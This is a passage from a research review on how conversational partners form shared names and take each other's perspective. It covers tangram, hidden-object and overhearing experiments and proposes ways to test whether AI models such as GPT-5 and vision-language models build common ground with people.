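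Brennan and Hanna, however, concluded from the wider evidence that listeners can sometimes use what they know about a partner early on. In *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension*, Barr and colleagues (2025) still describe the influence of common ground on moment-to-moment comprehension as controversial.

Evidence from speakers is ambiguous in the same way. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* describes a study by Stellmann and Brennan in which a speaker referred to a tangram with one partner for four rounds, with a second partner for the next four, and then with the original partner again. The speaker hedged after the first switch. By round 8, "the anchor" was the most recent and well-practised name, so simple priming from recent words would have favoured it. But on returning to the original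 partner, the speaker went smoothly back to the name they had used together. This shows that the name was tied to the partner, but not whether the speaker remembered that this partner shared the earlier view of the figure or the sight of the partner brought the old name to mind.

### Pacts that change with the job

Partners can also abandon an agreed name while still working together. Ibarra and Tanenhaus asked nine pairs of students to build three-dimensional animal puzzles. In the first phase, the partners picked out loose pieces without knowing what they were going to build, and one pair agreed to call a piece "the wrench". In the second phase, they added the pieces to an unfinished lion and abruptly switched to calling the same piece "the leg", without discussing the new name. On 16 occasions across the study, a piece renamed in this way turned out not to fit, and each time the partners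 returned to the earlier name.

A second experiment tested whether frequent use makes a name harder to give up. Fifteen pairs played a sliding puzzle with pictures of animals, some tangrams and some ordinary clip art. A move could uncover a second animal of the same kind, such as a clip-art camel when the pair had been calling a tangram "the camel". Speakers added a modifier to the name 19.6% of the time before the second animal appeared and 53.2% of the time afterwards. How often they had used the plain name did not reliably affect whether they modified it.

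This seems to conflict with the first loafer experiment, where four rounds of practice had twice the effect of one. But "loafer" still identified the shoe in set C, whereas "the camel" no longer identified one picture once there were two camels. People may keep a well-practised name only until it stops working. The study was also small, so it could have missed a modest effect of practice.

Tests of AI must therefore keep the objects and the goal the same when the partner changes. If a new person joins just as the pair moves from choosing charts to editing them, a new name could be due to the new task rather than the new person. Likewise, a model that drops an agreed name may be responding sensibly to a changed set of objects.

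### Pairs that never spoke to each other

An experimenter can use recorded games to estimate the role of shared history without bringing in new partners. Wang and colleagues did this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by comparing real pairs with pseudo-pairs, using recordings of 42 human pairs and 45 GPT-5 pairs playing a tangram game. The director described one of 20 pieces until the matcher found it, and the partners then swapped roles. Below, an "exchange" means everything a pair says about one target.

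GPT-5 can't click on a piece, so each one carried a two-letter tag. The matcher gave the tag only when the program asked for its choice, and the director was not allowed to mention it in a description. The researchers made and analysed the pseudo-pairs as follows:

1. The program takes an exchange from one real pair and looks for an exchange about the same object from another pair.
2. The two exchanges must come at nearly the same point in their sessions, at most two exchanges apart. Where possible, they must also have a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
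3. The program repeats this for other exchanges and combines the matches into a pseudo-pair. Both contributors have described the object before, but not to each other.
4. In real pairs and pseudo-pairs alike, another program finds words and phrases that both partners used. It ignores very common words and treats close variants, such as "the angular piece" and "angled form", as one item.
5. The researchers compare how many turns contain at least one shared item.

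If partners develop a vocabulary together, real pairs should share more words than pseudo-pairs. If partners use the same words only because they are looking at the same shapes, real pairs and pseudo-pairs should score about equally.

In the human data, about one in five turns in real pairs contained shared vocabulary. The odds of this were 6.85 times as high as in pseudo-pairs, which implies a rate of 3% or 4% for pseudo-pairs. Of the 21 human pseudo-pairs, 13 had no shared vocabulary.

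For GPT-5, the share of turns averaged 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 pairs coordinated without forming conceptual pacts. They attribute the shared vocabulary to the model's training and to its long descriptions, such as its description of a lime-green, three-pronged crown on a low rectangle.

Two copies of GPT-5 shared vocabulary in almost every turn even though they had never communicated. Studies that report only high lexical overlap in a real AI-AI pair therefore give no evidence that the pair agreed on a name.

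### What the ceiling hides

The stronger conclusion, that GPT-5 had no pacts, is less well supported. The pseudo-pairs scored 0.982, so even a perfect score for the real pairs would have been only 0.018 higher. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, compared with seven for people, and one shared item anywhere in a turn was enough for it to count. If two copies agreed to call a piece "the crown" but went on describing its colour, prongs and base, they would have a pact that the measure would not detect.

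The comparison depends on the few turns without any shared vocabulary. If the averages applied evenly to all turns, there would be about 43 such turns among the 2,039 in real pairs and nine among the 508 in pseudo-pairs. The researchers' statistical model gives an odds ratio of 1.26 for GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.61). This is clearly much weaker than the human effect, but shared history could still have a modest effect.

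Other results in the study suggest there may be such an effect. Dividing the number of different shared phrases by the number of exchanges gives 5.7 for real GPT-5 pairs and 3.4 for pseudo-pairs. For people, the figures are 0.21 and 0.07. The comparison is rough because the real sessions were longer. Longer sessions give phrases more chances to match, but many of the later matches are phrases that have already been counted. Wang and colleagues' own measure of how intensively pairs reused vocabulary was also slightly higher for real GPT-5 pairs than for pseudo-pairs in the middle of the sessions. They describe partner-specific grounding as marginal, which fits the data better than calling it absent.

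**The sessions were also short.** The program stopped a game the first time a director mentioned a tag, and this ended all 45 games. Each piece that came up was the target 1.72 times per session on average, compared with 3.93 times for people. Many pieces came up only once or twice, so a pair had little chance to establish a name and keep using it.

Wang and colleagues reply that people and GPT-5 already differed at the second mention of a piece. People's descriptions fell from 29.0 words to 15.3, while GPT-5's fell only from 71.7 to 69.1. This is good evidence that GPT-5 was slower to shorten its descriptions, but it doesn't answer the question about partners, because a director can keep a long description and still include a name the pair has agreed on.

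The stopping rule also affects the finding that GPT-5 pairs failed more often later in the game, which the researchers take as a sign that the pairs did not benefit from their history. There were 45 unsuccessful exchanges and 45 games, each of which ended with a mentioned tag, so the unsuccessful exchanges are almost certainly those endings. Failures would then come last in every game, whether or not the pair had learned anything.

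The human and AI controls also differ. GPT-5 pseudo-pairs had to describe exactly the same piece, while human pseudo-pairs only had to describe pieces with the same outline, which could differ in colour and size. All the GPT-5 games also used pictures from a single human session. The looser matching may have reduced the vocabulary that human pseudo-pairs shared, making the difference between real pairs and pseudo-pairs look larger for humans. It is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since people in real pairs also came to share more vocabulary as their games went on.

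A better measure would avoid the ceiling by counting only the main noun phrase in each description, or by counting shared items per hundred words. An experimenter could also focus on names that are rare across all pairs. If one pair in 45 calls a piece "the crown" and both partners keep doing so, that is more informative than both saying "rectangle". Games would also have to continue after a player mentions a tag, perhaps with the program removing the tag before the matcher sees it.

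Pairing a person with a model would be even more informative. The two are more likely than two copies of GPT-5 to start with different names, which makes it easier to see whether one has adopted the other's.

### A partner-switch test for an AI

Brennan and Clark's third experiment can be adapted to test whether an agreed name belongs to the pair. In the proposed version, the model acts as the director after it has settled on names with a person.

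The experimenter would first ask the model to name each tangram in several fresh sessions, to find out what it usually calls them. A person and the model would then play a few rounds, swapping roles so that the person can introduce names. The test would use only figures whose agreed name came from the person and was rarely the model's choice in the fresh sessions. Otherwise the model's usual preference could be mistaken for an agreement.

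The experimenter would then save the conversation and continue it from the same point under different conditions. This is an advantage of testing a model, because a human director can't meet both the old partner and a new one with exactly the same memories. The three conditions would be:

- **Same session.** The original person continues, and the model has the full record.
- **Fresh session.** The original person continues, but the model has no record of the earlier rounds. Any feature that saves memories between sessions is off.
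- **New person in the old session.** The model has the full record, and a notice informs it that someone who has not seen the conversation has taken over.

The same-session condition needs a notice of similar length, perhaps that the same person is back after a break. Otherwise, the model might change its descriptions just because a notice appeared. The objects and the goal would stay the same throughout. The main measure would be the model's first description of each figure, because the matcher's reply could influence later ones.

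| Condition | The name is a pact with the person | The model reuses names from its record | The name is the model's usual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Agreed name | Agreed name | Same name |
| Fresh session | The model's usual name or a full description | The model's usual name or a full description | Same name |
| New person in the old session | A fuller description or a different name | Agreed name | Same name |

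The fresh session shows whether the name depends on the earlier conversation at all, and the new person shows whether it depends on who took part. Priming belongs in the middle column because a recent word in the record should affect the next description whoever the matcher is. If the model used "the ice skater" equally often with the old partner and the new one, but not in a fresh session, it would be reusing the record without treating the name as an agreement.

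A fuller description for the new person would fit the pact account, but the model might only be allowing for a newcomer not knowing what "the ice skater" refers to. The loafer cards help separate these explanations because a newcomer would understand "loafer" as easily as "shoe". An experimenter could have the pair go through sets A and B, then change the person before set C. If the model kept "loafer" for the original person but said "shoe" to the newcomer, it would be harder to attribute the difference to what the newcomer could understand.

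Bringing the original person back would add a further check. The new person would first play long enough to establish a different name, as in Stellmann and Brennan's study. A model that favours recent words should keep the newer name, while one that ties names to people should return to the older one. A model that returns to the older name might still be using the person's label in the transcript as a memory cue, much as listeners may use a voice. To test this, the original person could send messages through the new person's account, with a notice explaining who wrote them. If the model followed the label despite the notice, that would suggest it was relying on a cue and not on an agreement with that person.

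The test should also cover the model as a matcher, because it can choose the wrong object if it treats everyone's names alike. Suppose the original person called figure 4 "the kneeling man", but most people who read that phrase without any history choose figure 9. The model should choose figure 4 when the original person says the phrase again, but figure 9 is the better choice when a newcomer says it. A model that just looks up the phrase in its record would choose figure 4 whoever says it.

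Human directors and matchers should be tested in the same conditions wherever possible, because the listening experiments show that people only partly tie a name to the partner they agreed it with. A model that sometimes carries a name over to a new person may be behaving much like people. The experimenter would average repeated runs from the same saved conversation, then compare pairs on the size of the drop from the old partner to the new one.

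## Testing whether partners allow for what the other can see and knows

A director who stops saying "the ice skater" and describes the figure in full for a newcomer is using *audience design*. *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) uses the term for the way speakers shape what they say for particular listeners, based on what those listeners know and have in mind at the time. For example, if you point at an empty chair and say "That woman is named Veronica", someone who saw her sitting there a minute ago will understand you, but someone who has just come in won't.

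Listeners rely on audience design too. They assume that the speaker chose words from which they could work out who or what was meant, which Clark and Murphy call the *design assumption*. In their example, Anne mentions to Pierre the man he met yesterday. Pierre met several men that day, but Jacques is the only one they both know he met, so he takes Anne to mean Jacques.

The director's choice of words and the matcher's reasoning about the director are different skills. One pair may find the right object because the director described it so fully that the matcher didn't have to consider what the director could see. Another may find it because the matcher worked out what a careless director meant. Both pairs get the same score, so an experimenter has to control one partner's behaviour to measure the other's skill.

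### The hidden candle

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested whether listeners allow for what the speaker can see. A listener and a speaker, called the director, sat on either side of an upright set of shelves with four rows of four slots. The listener could see into every slot, but some were closed on the director's side.

In one arrangement, the listener saw three candles of different sizes among other objects. The smallest stood in a closed slot, so the director saw only the other two. He told the listener to move "the small candle". He could only mean the smaller of the two candles he could see, but the hidden candle fitted his words better.

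The director was a research assistant following a script, so every listener heard the same ambiguous instruction. He worked from a photograph that showed the same slots blocked, making it clear that only objects both partners could see were part of the game. Listeners also took a turn on the director's side during practice. Because people might glance at a closed slot whatever it held, in control trials it contained an object that did not fit the instruction, such as a toy monkey.

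An eye tracker recorded where the 20 listeners looked. They looked at the closed slot an average of 1.01 times when it held an object that fit the description, such as a candle, and 0.65 times when it did not. Their first look at the hidden object came an average of 584 milliseconds before their first look at the right one. They reached for the hidden object in 23% of the test trials and went on to move it in 17%. Nobody reached for it in the control trials.

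Some listeners may have lost track of which slots were closed, so in a second experiment, 40 new listeners hid the objects themselves before the director gave the critical instruction. They still reached for the hidden object in 20% of test trials.

Keysar and colleagues conclude that people sometimes use an *egocentric heuristic*, meaning that they consider whatever fits from their own point of view and use common ground to correct themselves. They don't claim that listeners ignored the director's view completely. Listeners in the second experiment looked at shared objects more than three times as often as at hidden ones in the five seconds before the instruction. The results are consistent with common ground having either no influence on the first guess or a weak influence that a better-fitting object can outweigh.

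### Common ground from the start?

The hidden candle had an advantage over the shared one because it was the smallest. In *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) removed this advantage by using a hidden object identical to one that both partners could see. The hidden object still interfered, but listeners were always more likely to look at the shared one.

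Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus (2008), in *The Role Of Perspective In Identifying Domains Of Reference*, used adjectives to look for even earlier effects. A word such as "big" suggests that the speaker can see a smaller object of the same kind. From the earliest moments, listeners narrowed their search to objects with a contrast that both partners could see. In their 2025 summary of the debate, Barr et al. describe a newer view in which listeners weigh both perspectives at once, with weights that depend on the situation. Barr et al. think some findings don't fit this view either.

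These experiments all show that a hidden object can distract people and that knowing it is hidden reduces the distraction. Their results differ on timing, which matters less for an AI test because the experimenter usually sees only the final choice. The 23% figure is the most useful for AI testing. Adults who know what the director can see still sometimes reach for the wrong candle, so an occasional error by a model doesn't show that it lacks an ability people have.

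A correct choice is also hard to interpret. Rubio-Fernández (2016) argues in *The director task* that a matcher can perform perfectly by selective attention alone, ignoring the closed slots without thinking about the director's mind. Her experiment supported this, but other measures showed that people were thinking about what the director knew.

One way to measure the difference is to replace the director with a rule. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, cite two experiments from 2010 in which adults made more errors when following a director than when following a rule that excluded the same objects. An experimenter could give a model both versions with the same grids. A model that did well with the rule but badly with the director would be able to ignore the closed slots, but would not be working out that it should.

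### Directors who say more

Real directors choose their own words, and they know that there are cells they can't see into. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, tested how directors respond to knowing this. 83 pairs played over a chat window, with shapes that varied in colour and texture on a grid of nine cells. On some turns, curtains hid two of the cells from the director only.

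If the target was the only star in view, for example, "the star" distinguished it from everything else the director could see, but a curtain might have hidden another star. Directors used 1.25 more words when there were curtains, mostly to add the texture and sometimes the colour. They added only 0.56 words when a second star was in plain view. Matchers chose wrongly on 2.5% of turns.

The researchers explain this as a division of labour. Let *w* be how much weight a person gives to the partner's view, from 0 (only my own view counts) to 1 (full weight). The value of a given *w* is:

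*U*(*w*) = expected accuracy − *βw*

Here *β* is the mental effort of taking the other person's view. If this takes no effort, the best choice is *w* = 1. In the researchers' simulation with *β* = 0.1, the best weight was 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener. The accuracy term depends on what the partner does, so each person's best level of effort depends on how much effort they expect from the other. The director adds the texture in case the matcher forgets to disregard hidden objects, and would have no reason to add it if the matcher were certain to remember.

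The first experiment supports the claim that directors compensate, but it doesn't support the prediction of intermediate weights. Directors' behaviour fitted a weight close to 1, perhaps because the task was too easy for effort to matter.

A second experiment, with 116 pairs of participants, again used household objects like Keysar's. Some directors followed the old script and others chose their own words. The scripted instructions gave less information than listeners would expect from someone who knew that objects might be hidden, and listeners made fewer errors as they got used to this. The director's unusually unhelpful instructions therefore probably caused part of the 23% error rate.

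When an AI is the matcher, a scripted director can test whether it picks the right object even when the words alone point to the wrong one. A human director who speaks freely shows how often that problem arises in practice. It may be rare, because people add details that prevent it, so a model that never considers the director's view could do very well with such a partner.

### When speakers are hurried, or know more

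Speakers don't always allow for what their listener can see. In *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, Horton and Keysar (1996) had people describe simple shapes to a listener. The speaker saw a second shape next to the target, such as a larger circle next to a small target circle, and sometimes the listener could see it too. Unhurried speakers were more likely to say "small" when both partners could see the larger circle. Under time pressure this difference disappeared, which suggests that people first plan a description from their own point of view and correct it if they have time.

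The same design would work with a model as the director. The experimenter would show the model a second object that it knows the person can't see, and count how often its descriptions mention the contrast between the two objects. Limiting how much the model reasons before each message would roughly correspond to time pressure. A model that wrote "the small circle" only when its reasoning was turned off would resemble the hurried speakers.

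Partners can differ in what they know as well as in what they see. In *References in conversation between experts and novices* (1987), Isaacs and Clark had pairs of people, only some of whom knew New York, arrange postcards of the city's landmarks. Partners worked out who knew the city mostly from how they talked about the first few cards, without asking directly. Experts used fewer names and more descriptions once they realized their partner was a novice, and novices began to pick up the names.

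A current model can name most landmarks, so it will nearly always be the expert. An experimenter can recruit people who know a city and people who don't, and have the model direct both groups without telling it who knows the city. Its descriptions in the first round should be similar for both groups. If the model takes account of what its partner knows, it should then use names with people who know the city and say more about what the buildings look like to those who don't.

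### Models as matchers

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four older OpenAI models a four-by-four grid, both as a picture and as text. A dark background marked the cells the director couldn't see into. The prompt also told the models the director wanted an item "that they can see".

The models still often chose a hidden item. The researchers looked most closely at instructions that used the director's viewpoint, such as "the topmost" or "the leftmost" item. On these, o3 was right 97% of the time when no hidden item fitted the instruction, but only 37% when one did. The figures for o4-mini were 66% and 17%, and for GPT-4o 45% and 13%. Accuracy was lower with pictures than with text, but the pattern was similar, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

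Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine newer models with pictures of a tabletop. A partition hid one of three coloured blocks from a director on the far side. The researchers asked which blocks the director could see and, in a separate prompt, which block to move when the director said, for example, "move the largest block to the right". In a third prompt, they asked both questions in that order. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 12 scenes.

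| Model | What the director sees | Block to move | Block to move, after saying what the director sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without reasoning first, the models chose the hidden block 78% of the time. Seven of them also completed two control versions, one with no partition and one with the director on the model's own side of the table. In both, the right answer was the largest or smallest block the model could see. Every model got at least 11 of 12 right, so they could evidently see the blocks and understand the instruction.

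Zhang and colleagues compare the models to children, using the gap between the first two columns. Published gaps are about 0.44 for adults and up to 0.72 for children, and the models averaged 0.59. But a model can also get a small gap by doing badly on both questions. Kimi K2.6 has a gap of 5/12 (0.42), close to the adult figure, though it never moved the right block.

**Training data** could affect these results, because researchers have used the hidden-object puzzle since 2000 and descriptions of it are easy to find. Both groups generated new scenes, so the models can't have memorized the answers, but the models could still have learned to avoid whatever is behind the partition. Gemini 3.0 Pro also scored 12 out of 12 when the director was on the model's side of the table, where this rule gives the wrong answer, so its perfect score doesn't come from the rule alone. Any test of this kind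 needs a version in which the rule gives the wrong answer.

### The effect of asking what the director sees

In Zhang and colleagues' test, several models did much better once they had said what the director could see. Guo and colleagues found the opposite in October 2026, using 160 scenes that also showed blocks and a partition, with numbers painted on the blocks. When they simply told the models that the director had said "move the largest block", GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and GPT-6 Sol chose the block hidden from the director in at most 7% of replies. When they first asked which blocks the director could see, these models and GPT-6 Luna mostly answered correctly but chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the study, chose the hidden block only twice in 800 replies even after the question.

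GPT-5.5 chose the hidden block in 10 of 12 scenes in one study and almost never in the other, in both cases without first being asked about the director's view. Guo and colleagues point to differences in the scenes, labels and wording, but can't tell which matters. Reasoning may also matter, because their models reasoned at medium effort before answering.

The researchers think the visibility question changes how the model understands the request. After a question about the director's view, "Which number will you move?" can sound like a question about the model's own view. Results with other wordings support this. The visibility question had little effect when the researchers asked which block the director *meant*, and asking which block the director *wants* moved also reduced errors, by 12 to 76 points. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model whose reasoning the researchers could read, took "the largest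 block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of cases after the visibility question and 12% without it. When it chose the hidden block after the visibility question, it had nearly always noted that the director couldn't see that block.

Opening instead with a question about how many blocks were on the table changed the GPT models' error rate by at most 5.4 points, so the increase came from asking about the director's view in particular. An experimenter who wants to know both what a model thinks the director can see and what the model does should test these in separate conversations, or at least also run the same scenes without the extra question.

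The basic prompt also didn't make the right answer clear. Keysar's listeners knew that hidden objects weren't part of the game, but the prompt specified only when the director could see a block. The director might have known about the large block, and people sometimes refer to things they can't see. When Guo and colleagues added that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and was referring only to visible ones, fewer than 1% of replies reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block.

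This fixes the ambiguity but also gives away the answer. A model told that the words refer only to visible blocks can follow that as a rule, the shortcut Rubio-Fernández warned about. The researchers also tried telling the model only that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks, which left it to work out what "the largest block" meant. With this sentence, at most about 16% of any model's replies combined a correct report with the wrong block, compared with 11% to 83% under the basic prompt. This version would be the better prompt for testing perspective-taking.

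Numbering the blocks caused another problem, which letters would have avoided. Even with the full explanation, the six GPT models chose the right block in only 53% to 96% of replies. Most of their wrong choices were the visible block with the largest *number*.

### Seeing the same things from different places

Two partners can see all the same objects and still need to allow for each other's position. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, placed a speaker and a listener at different points in realistic 3D rooms and showed each the view from its own position. Both saw three balls. The target was blue on the speaker's screen, but all three balls were red on the listener's, so the speaker had to describe the target's location.

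In human pairs, the listener found the right ball in 87.6% of scenes, where a guess would be right a third of the time. When models wrote the descriptions, people found it in 64.9% of scenes with GPT-4o and 55.7% with LLaVA-1.5, an open model. People often described the target in relation to themselves or the listener, as in "on your left", while the models more often described it in relation to other objects in the room. These models are old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

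To train LLaVA-1.5, the researchers had it describe 200 targets and recorded which ball people chose. When a listener chose the wrong ball, they trained the model to treat the description as a better fit for that ball than for the target. After training, people chose the right ball more often (69.3% of the time, up from 58.9%), and the average description length fell from about 61 tokens to 16. In a sample the researchers analysed by hand, the share of descriptions that referred to the listener's position rose from 3.2% to 20.6%.

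Nobody had instructed the model to consider the listener's view, so it learned from the listeners' choices to use such phrases. It might have learned only that writing "on your left" helps, without working out what the listener sees. An experimenter could check by turning the listener around and leaving everything else in place. A model that allows for the listener's position should then change "left" to "right".

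### Private pictures

In the PhotoBook game, each player has a set of photographs that the other can't see, and the two have to find out by talking which ones they share. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each play the game with a copy of itself. Each model played 50 games of three rounds. In each round, each player marked three photographs as common or different, so a pair could score up to 18 points in a game and would earn about nine by guessing.

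| Pair | Score | Words | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

Some of the points that make GPT-4.1 seem close to people came from copying. Players sometimes announced their answers during the conversation, and their partners then gave the same ones. Copying works only when both players' correct answers are the same and in the same order, such as common, different, common. This was true in 56 of 150 rounds. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.10 points higher out of six in those rounds than in the others, while human pairs scored less than 0.1 points higher.

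These figures imply that GPT-4.1 scored about 4.6 out of six in the rounds where copying could not help, equivalent to 13.8 for a whole game. At that rate, most of its apparent lead over GPT-4o-mini's overall score disappears, though GPT-4o-mini also copied to some extent. A revised prompt that warned GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses reduced the difference from 1.10 points to 0.26. It also forbade mentioning file names, which could identify a shared photograph without any description.

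A player who copies a partner's answers is failing to keep track of who knows what. If the partner answers "common, different, common", that describes the partner's three photographs, and the player can't infer the order of their own from it. Experimenters can detect copying by making sure that the two players never need the same sequence of answers.

### Talking to what people think is a machine

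Audience design depends on what speakers believe about the listener, so people may talk differently to an AI even before it says anything. In *Lexical entrainment in spontaneous dialog* (1996), Brennan had people put questions to what they believed was a computer. When the replies used a different word for something than they had, people often switched to that word.

Branigan and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, isolated the effect of people's beliefs about a partner on their choice of words. People took turns with a partner at naming pictures and picking them out. Some thought the partner was a person and others a computer, but every partner's answers came from the same kind of script. People repeated the partner's words more often when they believed it was a computer, and most often when they believed it was a basic one. They were apparently choosing words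 they knew a limited partner would understand.

This makes lexical overlap harder to interpret in mixed pairs. If a person calls a basket "rect picnic" because the model did, they may have accepted the name, or they may think that the model won't understand anything else. A person who expects a machine to misunderstand will also add details, as directors did when there were curtains, which leaves the model less to work out and can hide its weaknesses as a matcher. Jones and colleagues found that people wrote longer descriptions for GPT-5 than for each other, though they may also have been imitating its long messages.

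Comparing human pairs with mixed pairs therefore changes both what the partner is and what the participant believes it is. To separate the two, an experimenter would need four groups. Half of the participants would play with a person and half with the model, and in each half, some would believe their partner was a person and the others that it was an AI. The experimenter would have to deceive some participants and tell them the truth afterwards.

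Several of the tangram and basket experiments asked participants at the end what they thought their partner was. This is easier but less informative, because a poor score may have led them to suspect an AI. Beliefs about computers also change with the technology. The people who simplified their language for a "basic" computer in 2011 had never used a chatbot that could write an essay, and someone who uses one every day may now expect it to understand more than a stranger would. Experimenters should ask participants before the first round what they expect their partner to be able to see, remember and understand.

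## Separating recognition of a description from asking for more

When a matcher picks the wrong object, the score doesn't show why. Suppose a director writes "the round basket with a handle" and two baskets on the matcher's screen fit that description. One matcher may choose wrongly because it can't connect the words to the picture. Another may see that two baskets fit and pick one without asking which is meant. Better vision would help only the first matcher, while asking questions would mainly help the second.

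Choosing without asking isn't always a mistake either. In the Stanford flower experiment, 85% of people asked for clarification when no flower stood out, but Clark and Bangerter report that only 45% did when one flower was slightly more noticeable. The others described its colour. Counting questions therefore can't show whether a matcher asks when it should. An experimenter has to control how much the description reveals and whether the matcher can reply.

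### Listeners who cannot reply

An overhearer hears the same words as the matcher but can't respond to them. Schober and Clark used this difference in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). While a director and a matcher worked through a set of tangram cards, overhearers tried to put the same cards in order from what they heard.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, report that matchers placed the cards almost perfectly. Overhearers, who heard every word, got about 80% right in round 1 and about 90% by round 4. "Late overhearers", whose recordings began with round 3, got only 68% to 73% right, even though they could stop and restart the recording.

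The collaborative model explains the difference, because a director stops describing a figure once the matcher accepts the description, even if an overhearer has not understood it. In an exchange that Clark and Bangerter quote, a director calls a figure "the rabbit" and the matcher answers with a doubtful "uhhh". The director adds that the rabbit is asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and the matcher says okay. The extra details also help an overhearer who was puzzled by "the rabbit", but the director would not have given them if the matcher had recognized the figure at once. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark list this experiment among those that confirmed the collaborative theory.

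Late overhearers had also missed the rounds in which the pairs worked out names for the figures. Different people in the 1989 experiment called the same figure "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign", so someone who first hears "the complacent one" in round 3 has little information to identify the figure.

Besides being able to ask for more, a matcher knows that the director is talking to her, and she may pay closer attention than an overhearer. Catchpole suggests comparing addressees and overhearers of a monologue, where neither can reply. If addressees still did better, part of their advantage in dialogue would come from being addressed rather than from anything they said.

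Overhearers do benefit from other people's questions. Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that they identified tangrams more accurately after hearing a dialogue than after hearing a monologue, and Catchpole replicated this. Fox Tree proposed two reasons. A dialogue can offer a second way of seeing a figure, as when one partner sees a chicken and the other an ice skater, and it contains more discourse markers, such as "oh" and "okay", which help listeners follow. Experimenters testing whether an AI can follow other people's conversation should therefore keep the matcher's half in the transcript.

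### Models as overhearers

*It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* (2024) describes the difference as one between building an understanding with somebody and passively receiving the result. An AI that reads a transcript of two people's conversation is in the second position. Wang, Li and colleagues tested seven models in it. (Their first author is Zhengxiang Wang, not the Wang of the study that compared real pairs with pseudo-pairs.)

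The experiment used 80 conversations that researchers at Stony Brook University had recorded in 2001 but never published, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Ten pairs of students had matched ten pictures of dogs over four rounds and ten pictures of baskets over another four. In each round, the matcher also had three extra pictures. Every pair matched all ten pictures correctly in every round. The models read the transcript of a round, saw the 13 pictures in a numbered grid, and had to list the ten targets in order.

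Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o averaged 46% to 77% accuracy, depending on the pictures, the round and where in the series they started reading. GPT-4o-mini did worse than GPT-4o, and the three open models (two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and Pixtral) never averaged more than 43%. Random guessing would give about 8%.

The students' 100% isn't a fair standard for these scores, because the student matchers could ask questions. In the 1989 experiment, being unable to ask lowered people's scores by about 20 percentage points in the first round. The best model average was 23.5 points below the students, so a good part of that gap could come from overhearing rather than from the model. Wang and colleagues didn't have people overhear the same conversations, which would have shown how much. The models also had an advantage over most human overhearers because they could use the whole transcript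 for every choice, but they couldn't hear tone of voice.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models, unlike human overhearers, failed to improve consistently as they read more rounds. That conclusion depends on requiring improvement from every starting round. When the four proprietary models started with round 1, six of their eight trends were reliably upward, by 1.9 to 3.5 points per round. The human overhearers in the 1989 study gained about ten points between rounds 1 and 4, or 3.3 per round. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved at about that rate on the dog pictures, though they started from a lower score and the human overhearers saw different pictures.

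Starting late did not hurt most of the models the way it hurt people. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did reliably better on both dogs and baskets the earlier it started. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 7 points higher on its first set of baskets when it started with round 2 instead of round 1. The round 2 transcripts are about half as long, so it had less text to sort through.

Much of the difficulty lay in sorting the text. When the researchers split the round 1 transcripts into separate exchanges and showed the models one exchange at a time, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 17.0 points with baskets and 13.4 with dogs. GPT-4o gained 15.8 points with dogs and a less certain 4.4 with baskets. When the models instead received all four transcripts at once, GPT-4o's score for round 4 fell by 25.8 points with baskets and 19.8 with dogs. A model can therefore fail because it loses track of which words belong to which object,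 even if it would recognize the object from those words alone.

Rewriting the transcripts as plain summaries, without the back-and-forth, made little consistent difference to either model, so the interaction that helps human overhearers apparently neither helped nor confused these models much. The order of the pictures in the grid mattered more. Across 30 runs of each first-round conversation that differed only in this order, the middle half of a model's scores on the basket pictures spanned 21.5 points on average. An experimenter who uses a single arrangement could easily mistake this variation for a difference between models.

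In the transcript experiment by Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, models improved quickly when they could read relevant earlier descriptions. This result and the effect of giving GPT-4o all four transcripts suggest that a model needs the right part of the history and can do worse with more of it. Those models also made different mistakes from people, so a human director paired with a model can't judge which descriptions it will misunderstand by imagining which ones would confuse a person, even if the model and a person both get 80% right.

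### What a correct choice proves

Bingham asked how much of the one-message task a program could do with no training on images at all in its matching step. The program, called TRACE, works as follows:

1. It keeps the nouns, verbs and conjunctions in the director's first message and adds the words "tangram figure".
2. It searches the web with this phrase and keeps seven images.
3. It tries to line up each image with each of the 12 tangrams, using distinctive points in the pictures. It also tries rotated copies and copies with light and dark reversed.
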